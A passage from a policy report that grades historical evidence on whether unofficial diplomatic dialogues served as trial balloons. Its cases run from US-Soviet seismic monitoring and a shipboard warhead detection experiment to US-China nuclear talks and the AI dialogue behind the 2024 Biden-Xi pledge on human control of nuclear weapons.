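The American physicist Thomas Cochran, who worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group, came to a similar idea by another route. He was trying to count secret American tests when he realised that seismometers outside the Nevada test site could detect them. A colleague suggested monitoring tests this way in both countries. In *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (Jeffrey Hughes, 2026), Cochran says that in January 1986 he showed draft letters to Reagan and Gorbachev to Vitaly Churkin, a young Soviet diplomat in Washington. Churkin insisted that the letters also call on the United States to stop testing, which ruined the plan. If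 the Soviet government was deliberately testing the idea, its embassy staff do not seem to have known.

Stone then suggested going through the Soviet Academy instead of the foreign ministry. In March 1986 Cochran presented his plan to Soviet scientists at a meeting in Virginia, and they liked it. Von Hippel saw Velikhov in Moscow in April, and the two arranged a workshop there for May with three candidates to do the monitoring. The US Geological Survey would have needed the Reagan administration's consent, and an international group of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States stopped testing too. That left Cochran's group, which agreed with the Academy on 28 May to set up three stations around the main test site in each country, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

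Before that trip, Cochran and the NRDC's chairman had briefed senior State Department officials, including the arms negotiator Paul Nitze. The deputy secretary replied with a short letter, asking them to bear US policy in mind but neither endorsing nor opposing the project. Cochran took this as permission to proceed. The letter shows officials tolerating an unofficial initiative, but nothing in it suggests they hoped to learn from the project.

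The Americans arrived in Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment but were told they could not go to the site. To get permission, Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum agreeing that the project did not need to record nuclear tests. The team then set up portable seismometers on a granite outcrop about 180 kilometres from the test site and later put permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep.

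Velikhov liked to tell a story in which the scientists acted before the Soviet leadership had decided. Members of the Politburo objected to letting foreigners in while the Americans offered nothing in return. When Gorbachev later wondered aloud whether to go ahead, Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there", according to Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*. In von Hippel's earlier version, the last word is "here", which may mean the Americans had only reached Moscow. Velikhov told Spencer that Gorbachev made no final decision but gave him "more or less freedom".

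The written record makes the project look more orderly. In a resolution of 9 July, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the Communist Party's Central Committee supported the scientists' agreement, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and accepted the advice in a memo of 25 June. The foreign minister, the defence minister and a deputy head of the KGB were among those who signed the memo. So the main ministries had considered the project more than a week before the Americans arrived, even if Velikhov had invited the Americans without full permission. The team started work on the first station on the day of the resolution, according to *The Glasnost tours* by the journalist David Hoffman (2010).

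### What the stations showed

The scientists first recorded earthquakes, because the Soviet Union was not testing. They later set off chemical explosions of known size and compared how the shock waves travelled. Velikhov told Spencer that the signal weakened about twice as much in the loose ground in Nevada as in the hard rock in Kazakhstan. A Soviet test therefore produced a stronger signal than an American test of the same power. Velikhov thought this explained why Washington had accused Moscow of exceeding the agreed limit of 150 kilotons.

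Three stations around a known site could not rule out tests elsewhere in a country as large as the Soviet Union. But they mattered politically, because Moscow had let foreigners install instruments on its territory after resisting this for most of the test ban talks. Congressman Edward Markey displayed one of the first recordings in the House of Representatives in August 1986. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet halt continued, but the administration would not agree, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Congress forced an end to American testing with a 1992 law. By then the Cold War was over, so the seismometers were only a small part of the reason.

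The Pentagon opposed the seismic monitoring demonstration largely because its success would force opponents of a test ban to argue openly that the United States needed to keep testing. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, an aide to the assistant defence secretary Richard Perle, explained that the government had made verification its main public objection to a ban because it was "such a 'showstopper'". According to Cochran, Perle refused Soviet scientists visas for the Nevada stations unless they first heard a presentation about a rival method at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. That method measured a bomb's power using a cable in a hole beside it, so it could not detect hidden tests.

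### A warhead in the Black Sea

By 1989 the Soviet and US governments were negotiating large cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviets also wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Americans replied that inspectors could not tell these from conventional cruise missiles, and the US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors aboard its ships.

Gorbachev had made the Soviet case harder to believe. A Soviet chemist told Velikhov that he could detect warheads from kilometres away, and Velikhov passed this on without checking it. Gorbachev then announced that Soviet scientists could find nuclear weapons on ships without going aboard. Roald Sagdeev, who headed the Soviet space research institute, thought the claim was nonsense and proposed a joint study with the FAS. His committee's paper for a February 1988 workshop in Florida found no technical basis for Gorbachev's claim.

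Cochran recalled that he and Velikhov settled on a practical experiment during a flight from Reno to Washington, after Velikhov asked what they should do next. On 5 July 1989 the Americans boarded the Soviet cruiser Slava off Yalta and placed a radiation detector on a launch tube that held a nuclear cruise missile. In about 20 minutes the detector picked up gamma rays from uranium and plutonium through some eight centimetres of steel. A Soviet team detected neutrons from the same warhead from a helicopter up to 70 metres away.

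The experiment was easier than a real inspection because the warhead was exposed above deck. Cochran himself did not think this method could verify a limit on such missiles. The experiment also showed that a host can give away information about its weapons by admitting inspectors. Yuli Khariton, the Soviet Union's most senior weapons designer, had objected that the Americans could work out the warhead's design from the gamma rays, but Gorbachev overruled him. Designers at an American weapons laboratory later found a design that matched the readings fairly well, though von Hippel doubts that this harmed Soviet security.

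The 1991 nuclear treaty left these missiles out. The two sides instead agreed on a political limit of 880 each, with an annual exchange of numbers but no inspections. This report does not grade the experiment as a trial balloon because it did not test an undecided idea. Moscow had already officially proposed that the two governments try detecting warheads on ships together. When Washington showed no interest, Moscow carried out a demonstration with private Americans.

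### Trial balloon, private initiative or propaganda

The conversation in Copenhagen is a better candidate for a trial balloon. Velikhov had spoken to Gorbachev and Akhromeyev, he raised the idea without formal authority, and Moscow could easily have disowned a remark at a physics conference. But Velikhov seems to have been looking for a partner. He did not claim to Spencer that Gorbachev was waiting to hear how Americans would react. Moscow already knew that the Reagan administration opposed a test ban, and because von Hippel supported one, his reaction would have revealed little about what the administration would accept.

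The geophysicists Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, credit scientists on both sides with starting the project, and Cochran's account supports them. A similar attempt by Velikhov in February 1987 also supports them, because in that case at least, the scientist proposed the idea and officials only decided whether to allow it. He asked the Central Committee to open a secret laser site that the Pentagon had described as a weapon against satellites. Hoffman found that the staff advised against it because visitors would see how old the equipment was, and the committee refused within a week.

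The monitoring project gets grade 3 because Velikhov consulted the leadership beforehand and went back to it afterwards. It falls short of grade 1 because neither he nor anyone else has described the project as a way to learn the American reaction before Moscow decided. The argument for grade 1 is that he advised Gorbachev and held a high post in a state academy, so he is close to being an official describing how he floated an idea. The resolution of July 1986 is an archived instruction, but it concerns carrying out and publicising the project.

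The publicity is the best evidence for the third reading. In the same resolution, the Central Committee told its propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in Pravda and a television report from one of the stations. Cochran said that Velikhov was "using us" to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness. The agreement also required the Americans to switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed, so the stations would not have recorded the tests. Hoffman attributes this requirement to the military's objections.

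American conservatives had long accused Pugwash, whose conferences had started many of these contacts, of serving Soviet propaganda. *The Pugwash Connection*, a column from the start of Reagan's presidency on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, claims that a Pugwash conference in the Netherlands had set the latest propaganda line, which included a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The most quoted version of this charge came after Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Frank Gaffney, who had worked in Reagan's Pentagon, said in the Washington Examiner's *Pugwashing the Truth* that most members may have been dupes, but that the nature of the operation "made them unwitting tools of the Kremlin".

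When von Hippel first visited Moscow, in 1983, he and his colleagues worried that their hosts would use them for propaganda. After a day of talks, he decided that Velikhov wanted the same things they did. His change of mind is weak evidence against the charge that the scientists were unwitting tools, because someone who is being used without knowing it can be just as sincere.

The missile defence talks are a stronger reply to the charge of propaganda, because the Americans were trying to change Soviet policy and eventually did. Soviet scientists also contradicted their own government in front of foreigners, as Sagdeev's committee did over the detection of warheads. In May 1988 Sagdeev signed a joint proposal with the FAS to ban nuclear reactors in Earth orbit, where the Soviet Union had dozens. Supporters of the reactors countered through the state news agency, which would be unlikely if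 the proposal were part of a propaganda campaign.

The monitoring project served Soviet propaganda, and some of the Americans knew it. That did not make the recordings false, and the American seismologists who had installed the instruments could judge them. Gaffney's charge is more damaging if the project misled Americans about Soviet intentions, but the critics look mistaken on that point, because in December 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let American inspectors verify this on Soviet soil.

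## US–China nuclear and military dialogues since 2004

Sarah Beran told NPR that at an unofficial meeting "we floated some ideas" about resuming the military talks that China cut off in 2022, and formal negotiations followed. No official in the Cold War cases described floating an idea at an unofficial meeting.

Gordon (2023) reported in *Pentagon Seeks ‘Escalation Management’ With China, Top Policy Official Says* that, at the start of August 2023, the Pentagon had made no significant progress towards regular contact with the Chinese military. In November, Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in Woodside, California, to restart formal military talks. On 8 and 9 January 2024, a Chinese major general led a delegation to the Pentagon for talks on defence policy, according to Kuramitsu (2024) in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

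The unofficial half rests on Beran's word, which no Chinese official or participant has confirmed. She did not say which dialogues she meant, when they met or who spoke. "We" could mean that White House officials asked outsiders to raise the ideas, or that officials attended a Track 1.5 meeting and raised them in person. Nor did she say how the Chinese replied, or whether their reply changed Washington's later proposals. She is about to become president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs several Track II discussions, so she has some reason to speak well of them. Even so, her account is still graded 1 and is the clearest evidence available.

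Resuming the talks was a mild proposal. Washington had openly wanted them back, and a senior Pentagon official told reporters in August 2023 that she would be "delighted" to have more channels. Deniability can only have covered the terms, such as whether Washington would accept talks at a more junior level than it wanted, and a refusal would have done little harm. The implications for an idea like foreign inspection of data centres are unclear, because officials would have more reason to hide their interest but would also lose more if someone exposed it.

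### The Pentagon's nuclear dialogue

The Pentagon had already paid for a much longer series of unofficial meetings, on nuclear weapons. In 2002 Bates Gill, an American China specialist, held an informal roundtable on the subject in Beijing, and he and other participants then lobbied Washington for regular meetings. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, funded the meetings. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) counts 22 between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. They cost the agency about $5 million, or some $230,000 each.

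The fullest account of the meetings is *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020), by David Santoro and Robert Gromoll, two Americans who attended many of them. Santoro helped to organise the dialogue at the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, and Gromoll had worked on nonproliferation at the State Department. The Pentagon agency that paid for the dialogue also paid for their review. The Chinese partners were two institutes, one affiliated with the armed forces and the other with the Foreign Ministry. Serving officials sat alongside academics and retired generals, which made these Track 1.5 meetings.

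Progress was slow. The Chinese participants brought stilted talking points to the early meetings, and it took three to five years before they would say that a subject was under debate in Beijing. Agreeing on vocabulary took about as long. When Americans spoke of strengthening "deterrence", the Chinese looked alarmed because they associated the word with blackmail. Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away at first, later sat silently against the back wall, and eventually presented papers. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011) attributes the force's early reluctance to inexperience, on the grounds that Chinese nuclear weapons scientists had equally sensitive secrets and took part anyway.

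The organisers also ran tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. They set some of them in fictitious countries or in India and Pakistan so that people could speak more freely. This is another way to raise an awkward idea without proposing it, but it has limits. When asked what China would do in an exercise about the collapse of North Korea, the Chinese team asked what the Americans recommended. Its members later explained that they had to be careful because Beijing would have trouble with North Korea if word of the discussion got out.

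### Trial balloons that nobody has named

American officials were closely involved. Santoro and Gromoll write that before meetings the organisers consulted the State and Defense departments about "timing, substance, and US messaging priorities", and kept them informed of what happened. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that organisers also briefed several government staffs in Washington and two military commands afterwards. Christopher Twomey, who ran the Hawaii meetings, called them "officially unofficial" in an article by the Naval Postgraduate School, where he taught. He said they allowed some communication that "can be walked away from if somebody says something out of turn".

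This is good grade 3 evidence. Messaging priorities are not trial balloons, however, since a government that wants a message delivered has usually decided what it thinks. The most suggestive remark is from Brad Roberts, the editor of *Taking Stock*, who writes that the dialogue informed US policy "in part by floating a few trial balloons". He was well placed to know, having attended most of the meetings, helped to organise some of them and served as a senior Pentagon official for nuclear policy from 2009 to 2013. But he does not name any of the ideas or say whether officials had asked anyone to float them. Wheeler also lists floating trial balloons among the uses of such talks without giving an example. If Roberts described a trial balloon from his own years at the Pentagon, the dialogue would move up to grade 1.

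One possible example is a paper that Linton Brooks, a former US arms control negotiator, presented in Hawaii in June 2011. The United States was then developing long-range conventional weapons that could strike quickly, and China feared that the United States might use them against Chinese nuclear forces. Brooks proposed that the two countries agree on a procedure for notifying China of launches and that their military staffs rehearse it together. He also proposed that government experts from both countries spend several days analysing what American missile defences could do against Chinese missiles. Like the registration of training runs, both ideas would have required a government to tell a rival about technology it would rather keep secret.

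Serving officials attended, including some from the defence secretary's office, the State Department and two military commands, according to *US-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VI* (Lindsey, Glosny and Twomey, 2011). But Wheeler traces the notification idea to a paper by two researchers at the National Defense University, and the missile defence idea to a suggestion that Hu Side, a leading Chinese nuclear scientist, had made in Beijing seven months earlier. Neither origin points to an official who wanted to test a reaction. Brooks was also one of Wheeler's sources for the complaint that such meetings rarely lead governments to act on even modest ideas, which might have frustrated him less if a government office had been waiting for the answer.

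### The probe on mutual vulnerability

Santoro and Gromoll write that Chinese delegations "probed" for interest in a joint pledge to accept mutual vulnerability, the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other and escape retaliation. China had far fewer weapons than the United States, and its experts worried that an American first strike could destroy most of them and that missile defences could stop the rest. In practice, the pledge would have obliged the United States to limit its missile defences.

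Some very senior members of the American delegation readily agreed that mutual vulnerability with China was already an "objective fact". But they said that no president could tell the public, Congress and allies such as Japan that the United States accepted it. At most, Washington could say that it sought "strategic stability" with China. According to Roberts, the Americans also explained to the Chinese that some US policymakers feared Communist Party leaders would see accepting mutual vulnerability as appeasement and act more boldly in a crisis.

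US officials could hardly have given that answer in an official meeting, because conceding the fact on the record would have amounted to the statement that no president could make. The Chinese learned that the obstacle was political, and roughly which audiences were behind it. They seem to have been partly satisfied, since they could read "strategic stability" as a tacit admission. Yet they kept raising the subject for years and still expected the pledge eventually, perhaps because the Americans' private candour made the public refusal look temporary.

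It is less clear whether officials in Beijing had set up the probe. Chinese participants told Americans that they held coordination sessions before meetings, according to Wheeler, and at a related Track II meeting in 2019 their comments on mutual vulnerability were visibly coordinated. Serving Chinese officers and diplomats attended the main dialogue and could report the answers. This evidence is enough for grade 3. The Chinese were also trying to persuade the Americans. Their persistence counts against the probe being only a test, because a government that only wanted to know the American reaction had its answer after a few meetings.

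### Chinese interest in inspections

Participants also discussed inspection. Early on, the Chinese participants would not accept that they had anything to learn from US–Soviet arms control, and one compared American requests for openness to a house guest asking to see the bedroom and then looking in the closets. They argued that secrecy protects a small arsenal because an attacker cannot destroy weapons it cannot find.

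The Chinese participants later changed their tone, asking how countries verify treaties and even suggesting that Chinese representatives observe US–Russian negotiations and mock inspections. Several said that "structured verification", meaning checks on specific items under a narrow agreement, might be easier for China to accept than general openness. They also thought a compromise reached in three-way talks with Russia would be less awkward in Beijing than one that looked like surrender to American pressure. In 2016 they reported that China's armed forces had orders to work out how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before China could join negotiations.

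Santoro and Gromoll thought this interest seemed genuine. Roberts, who had heard many of the same discussions, concluded that China was "highly unlikely to join nuclear arms control any time soon". His prediction has held so far. China refused in 2020 when the Trump administration pressed it to join talks with Russia. Both views may be right if the experts were curious but their leaders were unwilling. The Chinese may also have asked about mock inspections to gather information for the armed forces' study, not to hint at an offer.

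### How unofficial talks can replace official ones

The Americans mainly wanted to prepare for official nuclear talks, but the Chinese experts' views did not reliably indicate what their government would do. After a friendly summit between Barack Obama and Xi in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend that Beijing accept the American invitation. The organisers were ready to draft an agenda, but Beijing did not accept. According to Roberts, the Party rejected what appeared to be the unanimous advice of its own experts, one of whom admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us".

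In this case, a favourable reaction misled the people who heard it, though the Chinese participants were not being deceptive. By the middle of the decade they were also warning that Beijing was not ready. Experts can usually say both whether they like an idea and whether their government will accept it, and the Americans should have given more weight to the second judgment.

Beijing had several reasons to refuse. As the weaker nuclear power, it expected Washington to press for details of its forces, and it did not want nuclear weapons to become central to the relationship. At a summit in 2006 it had agreed to a dialogue, but this led to only one official seminar, at the Pentagon in April 2008. Later that year, China postponed the next session over American arms sales to Taiwan. Its standard reply to later requests was that it would engage "when the conditions are ripe".

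The Chinese then began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had regular and successful unofficial ones. The Americans replied that this was a serious mistake and could put the unofficial meetings at risk. They repeated their demand for official talks in the subtitle of Pacific Forum CSIS's 2015 conference report, *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations: Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue*.

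China's actions are stronger evidence than its experts' statements. The United States offered an official briefing on its 2010 review of nuclear policy, partly to show that some things were available only through official talks. China declined, and Santoro and Gromoll had no doubt that it expected to get the information elsewhere. It also declined an official technical briefing on an American anti-missile system intended for South Korea. Chinese participants then heard a briefing on the same system at a Track 1.5 meeting, where their questions were so specific that they had evidently prepared for it. There they got the information without having to answer questions about their own forces in return.

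In 2018 the Chinese did not host the Beijing meeting. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general who took part in the dialogue, attributes this to new US sanctions against the Chinese military's equipment department. No officers from China's missile force attended the 2019 meeting in Hawaii. The Pentagon agency withdrew its support that year, and the dialogue formally ended in early 2020. Roberts gives several reasons, including a decline in new insights and the wish to spend the money on other dialogues. One prominent reason was that the US government had threatened to end the dialogue if China would not move to official talks, and felt it had to carry out the threat.

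The Track 1.5 dialogue is the main evidence that unofficial talks can replace official ones. It shows that unofficial talks can make it easier to refuse official ones, but not that they caused China's refusal. China had also been reluctant to begin a high-level nuclear dialogue after a summit in 1997, years before the Track 1.5 meetings began. If those meetings had been the chief obstacle, ending them should have helped, yet the next official nuclear talks did not take place until November 2023, just before the Woodside summit. They were the first since 2019, according to GZERO Media's *To get closer, the US and China talk nukes*, and they soon stalled. A pandemic and much worse relations may explain the delay, so it does not rule out the meetings as the chief obstacle.

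In the trial-balloon theory, an unofficial meeting is a step towards a formal proposal. The theory does not easily explain unofficial talks that replace official ones. A government satisfied with what it learns unofficially may prefer to continue that way indefinitely, especially if the other side is paying for the meetings.

Santoro and Gromoll concede that the dialogue failed to produce official talks, but maintain that it was worthwhile. They write that the Americans revealed more, though most of it was already public, while the Chinese shared more significant information that was available nowhere else. In their best example, some Chinese participants believed that destroying American satellites early in a war would de-escalate it, because the United States would be unable to fight on. The Americans told them that such an attack could even justify a nuclear response, and the Chinese seemed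 incredulous. Correcting a mistake like that could matter a great deal in a crisis, even without official talks.

Critics saw less value in the exchange. John Tkacik, a former China specialist at the State Department, said in 2012 that the American delegates were "negotiating with themselves while the Chinese look on with amusement". His assessment seems too harsh, given how much Roberts, Wheeler and the Pacific Forum reviewers report learning about Chinese debates. But most of the benefits they describe came from learning how a rival thinks rather than from testing proposals.

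### Did the unofficial label get around Congress?

Tkacik was speaking to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. According to its article *Secret Talks with Chi-Coms*, the Pentagon kept the talks secret to avoid upsetting Congress, which in 2000 had limited official military exchanges with China involving nuclear forces. If so, the unofficial label would have given officials deniability at home as well as abroad.

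There is little evidence for this. In the same article, officials say the talks were called Track II because China had refused official ones, which fits every other account. The Pentagon also spent years asking for official nuclear talks and held the April 2008 seminar in its own building. It would hardly have done so if it had chosen the unofficial format to avoid the law.

The talks were not very secret either. The organisers openly called the 2006 Beijing meeting "track 1.5" in CSIS's summary, *Conference on U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2006). The 2011 report on the Hawaii meeting, which the Pentagon's partners cleared for public release, names the Pentagon agency as sponsor and gives the project's cost as $178,903. Wheeler wrote his 2014 paper to support a study that Congress had ordered. The unofficial format may have spared the organisers some legal questions, since Lindsey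 and colleagues mention that participants at earlier meetings had raised the defence act for fiscal year 2000 as an obstacle to better military relations. However, nobody has produced evidence that this was the format's purpose.

### The talks of 2024

The nuclear discussions resumed in March 2024 without the Pentagon's old programme. Santoro organised a two-day meeting in a Shanghai hotel, where about half a dozen American scholars and former officials met Chinese scholars and analysts, some of them retired officers. In June, *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters story published by Dawn, gave the first public account of the meeting.

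The Americans said they were worried that China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese replied that they were "absolutely convinced" they could win with conventional forces alone. Santoro described this exchange, and Lyle Morris, another American delegate, corroborated his account of the talks. The Chinese delegates and the defence ministry in Beijing did not respond to Reuters. The State Department said it had known about the meeting but not taken part, and that such discussions could not replace formal negotiations. Santoro was preparing a private report on the meeting for the US government.

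Nobody in this account floated a proposal, so the meeting gets no grade. As with the Chinese warning of 2020, one side used an unofficial meeting to say something about its intentions, but this time there is no sign that officials had sent the message. The reassurance is also what economists call cheap talk, because a Chinese government that planned to make nuclear threats would want its experts to say the same thing. Five months earlier, the Pentagon had concluded that China would consider using nuclear weapons if defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. The Americans had asked what would happen if China lost the conventional war, but the reassurance depended on China winning it.

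The Chinese delegates added that Beijing had no interest in matching the American arsenal, and that nothing had changed. The first claim may well be true. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026), which argues for more Track II dialogue on these risks, put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads and expected it to reach 1,000 by 2030. The United States had about 1,770 deployed in 2024. The second claim is harder to accept. In 2008 Chinese participants had told the Americans that Party leaders wanted to improve China's nuclear forces before enlarging them, because a large increase would not fit with its "peaceful rise". Santoro (2022) notes in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that by June 2021 public evidence showed that China was building more than 100 new missile silos. The 2008 statement may have been an accurate account of the leaders' view at the time,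 but Americans who relied on it a decade later would have been badly out of date.

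## Human control of nuclear weapons: the strongest AI case

At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same sentence appears in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). American and Chinese experts had agreed on this principle in an unofficial dialogue at least seven months earlier, which makes it the best AI example of an idea that may have passed from Track II into official policy.

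People who credit the dialogue often conflate several claims. The unofficial talks may have made both governments more comfortable with the principle or supplied its wording, or officials may have used them to find out how the other side would react. Only the last would make the principle a trial balloon.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at a forum in Beijing. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the centre's chairperson, about starting a US–China dialogue. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account at a public event recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and the second in Munich in February 2020, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial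 Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*. The two teams had met 14 times by June 2026.

Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, traced it to an earlier conversation with "a very senior leader", whom he did not name. If he meant someone in the Chinese government, Beijing knew about the project from the beginning. Even that would not show that anyone in Beijing or Washington had a nuclear rule to try out.

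Former senior officials led the talks. Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* reported that Fu had been vice foreign minister and had chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. Her first American counterpart was John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, later took over the American team. By Xiao's count, nearly 30 Chinese experts have contributed.

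Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining how it understood various topics. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought the memos on how AI systems fail had in some respects more impact than the others. Hawks in either country could argue that caution was pointless because the other side did not understand the dangers and would rush ahead anyway. A Chinese memo that described the dangers accurately made that argument harder to sustain.

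The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider designed many of them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Her first set included AI and nuclear use, and she was surprised that the participants were ready to discuss it. Sometimes the Chinese team wrote the scenarios, and the Americans could learn from its choices what worried it most.

Participants have disclosed little about how they briefed their governments. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, said in 2026 that the aim was to "inform or educate" officials where appropriate, but he described no particular briefing. Xiao mentioned internal meetings among the Chinese experts but not reports to ministries. The best account of briefing comes instead from a DefenseScoop article on a dialogue in Thailand whose host it does not name. A former senior official in that dialogue said that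 former officials could "basically debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.

### From the 2020 essays to Lima

The dialogue's first public results did not mention nuclear launch decisions. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) contains an essay by each of them about the first three rounds. Fu thought a complete ban on AI weapons was out of reach and wanted rules for them instead. She reported a Chinese proposal to sort weapons into five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify what humans had to do at each level. Allen described discussions about whether certain targets should be off limits to AI weapons and whether developers should exclude certain data from the weapons' training. Both teams agreed that these weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".

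A reader could extend that last principle to nuclear weapons, but neither Fu nor Allen did. The US government made the connection publicly before the dialogue did. In 2022 it joined Britain and France in committing to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon's nuclear policy review that October included a similar promise. Kahl was running Pentagon policy at the time, so when he later joined the dialogue, he brought a rule his department had already adopted.

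American officials then tried to get other countries to accept the rule. In February 2023 the State Department put the three-country commitment into a draft declaration on military AI. In June Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced that the White House would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise a nuclear strike without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. By November the State Department had removed the commitment from the declaration. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, explained that many governments welcomed it but that it risked becoming a "stumbling block", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023).

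Just before the Woodside summit that November, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources who expected Biden and Xi to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* notes that no such announcement followed. Nobody has identified the sources, but if an official in either capital planted the story to test reactions, it was an ordinary press trial balloon.

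In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* made public the experts' shared view that humans must control, and be responsible for, "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". That spring, the State Department was publicly asking China and Russia for an assurance on the matter, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

The official talks in Geneva on 14 May did not produce an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. In September, China declined to endorse a Seoul conference declaration that included the principle of human control. Xi accepted the principle in Lima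 two months later.

### Did the dialogue prepare the ground?

Jack Shanahan has given the strongest testimony that Track II talks contributed to the Lima agreement. A retired Air Force general, he was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and joined unofficial talks with the Chinese in about 2020. In September 2026 he told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" about the subject in Track II. He already had this role in mind six months before Lima, when he told DefenseScoop that he hoped unofficial talks on subjects such as AI and nuclear command would inform the official ones.

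But Shanahan did not say which dialogue he meant or how its results reached the negotiators. "Only possible" is also a claim about what would have happened without the dialogue, which a participant can't easily judge unless he also knows what went on in the official negotiations. The Brookings commentary *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* claims credit more directly, stating that five years of Brookings's own dialogue laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision. Kahl was more careful at the 2025 event, saying that agreement on the principle had "come to light" in the dialogue and that his team was proud to see the presidents endorse it.

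Sullivan gives a different account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), where he writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. The Chinese distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would separate Beijing from Moscow. He calls Track II discussions "valuable" but does not credit them for the statement, and he says they cannot replace official talks. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also attributes the result to "a year of grinding diplomacy".

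Sullivan has as much reason to credit official diplomacy as Brookings has to credit its dialogue. The Chinese accounts are a partial check on both. The Foreign Ministry mentions the official AI talks and the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions on AI just before its sentence on nuclear weapons, but not unofficial meetings. More surprisingly, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, one of the dialogue's hosts, also describes the Lima consensus without crediting Track II in the centre's report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He calls such dialogue a "supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks. A Chinese scholar may prefer not to suggest that his colleagues gave Xi the idea, so his silence is only weak evidence that they did not.

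Some writers, including MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also credit the dialogue with helping to bring about the official talks in Geneva. They may be right, but the Geneva talks were a questionable success. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue, called the official meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations. More than four years of unofficial talks had not ensured that each government knew what the other wanted to discuss.

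The four-step evidence scale is meant for tests of an idea, but its ranking of sources also works for claims of influence. The claim that unofficial talks prepared the ground rates the equivalent of grade 2, because participants assert it and no negotiator has confirmed it. It is probably true in the modest sense that the dialogue gave a few dozen well-connected people in each country, or at least in China, practice in discussing AI and nuclear weapons before their governments were willing to. No one knows whether Xi would have refused without it.

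### Who supplied the wording?

The texts themselves are the only public evidence on this point, since neither government has released its drafts.

| Date | Text | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Commitment by the US, Britain and France | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| April 2024 | Brookings, on the experts' shared view | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
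| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The Lima sentence is closer in scope to the experts' version than to the 2022 commitment, because it covers only the decision itself. The 2022 commitment also covers the steps that inform the decision, so it would restrict an AI system that sorted warning data for the president. If the negotiators were looking for a narrower principle that Beijing could accept, they already had one in the Brookings article that Chinese experts could accept.

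However, the phrase "maintain human control" is in the 2022 commitment, and cutting that text down to its least controversial part would produce something like the Lima sentence. Sullivan had also described a narrower aim in 2023, before Brookings published the experts' version. The experts may have taken their wording from American policy. Their version also made humans "responsible" for the decision, which the presidents left out.

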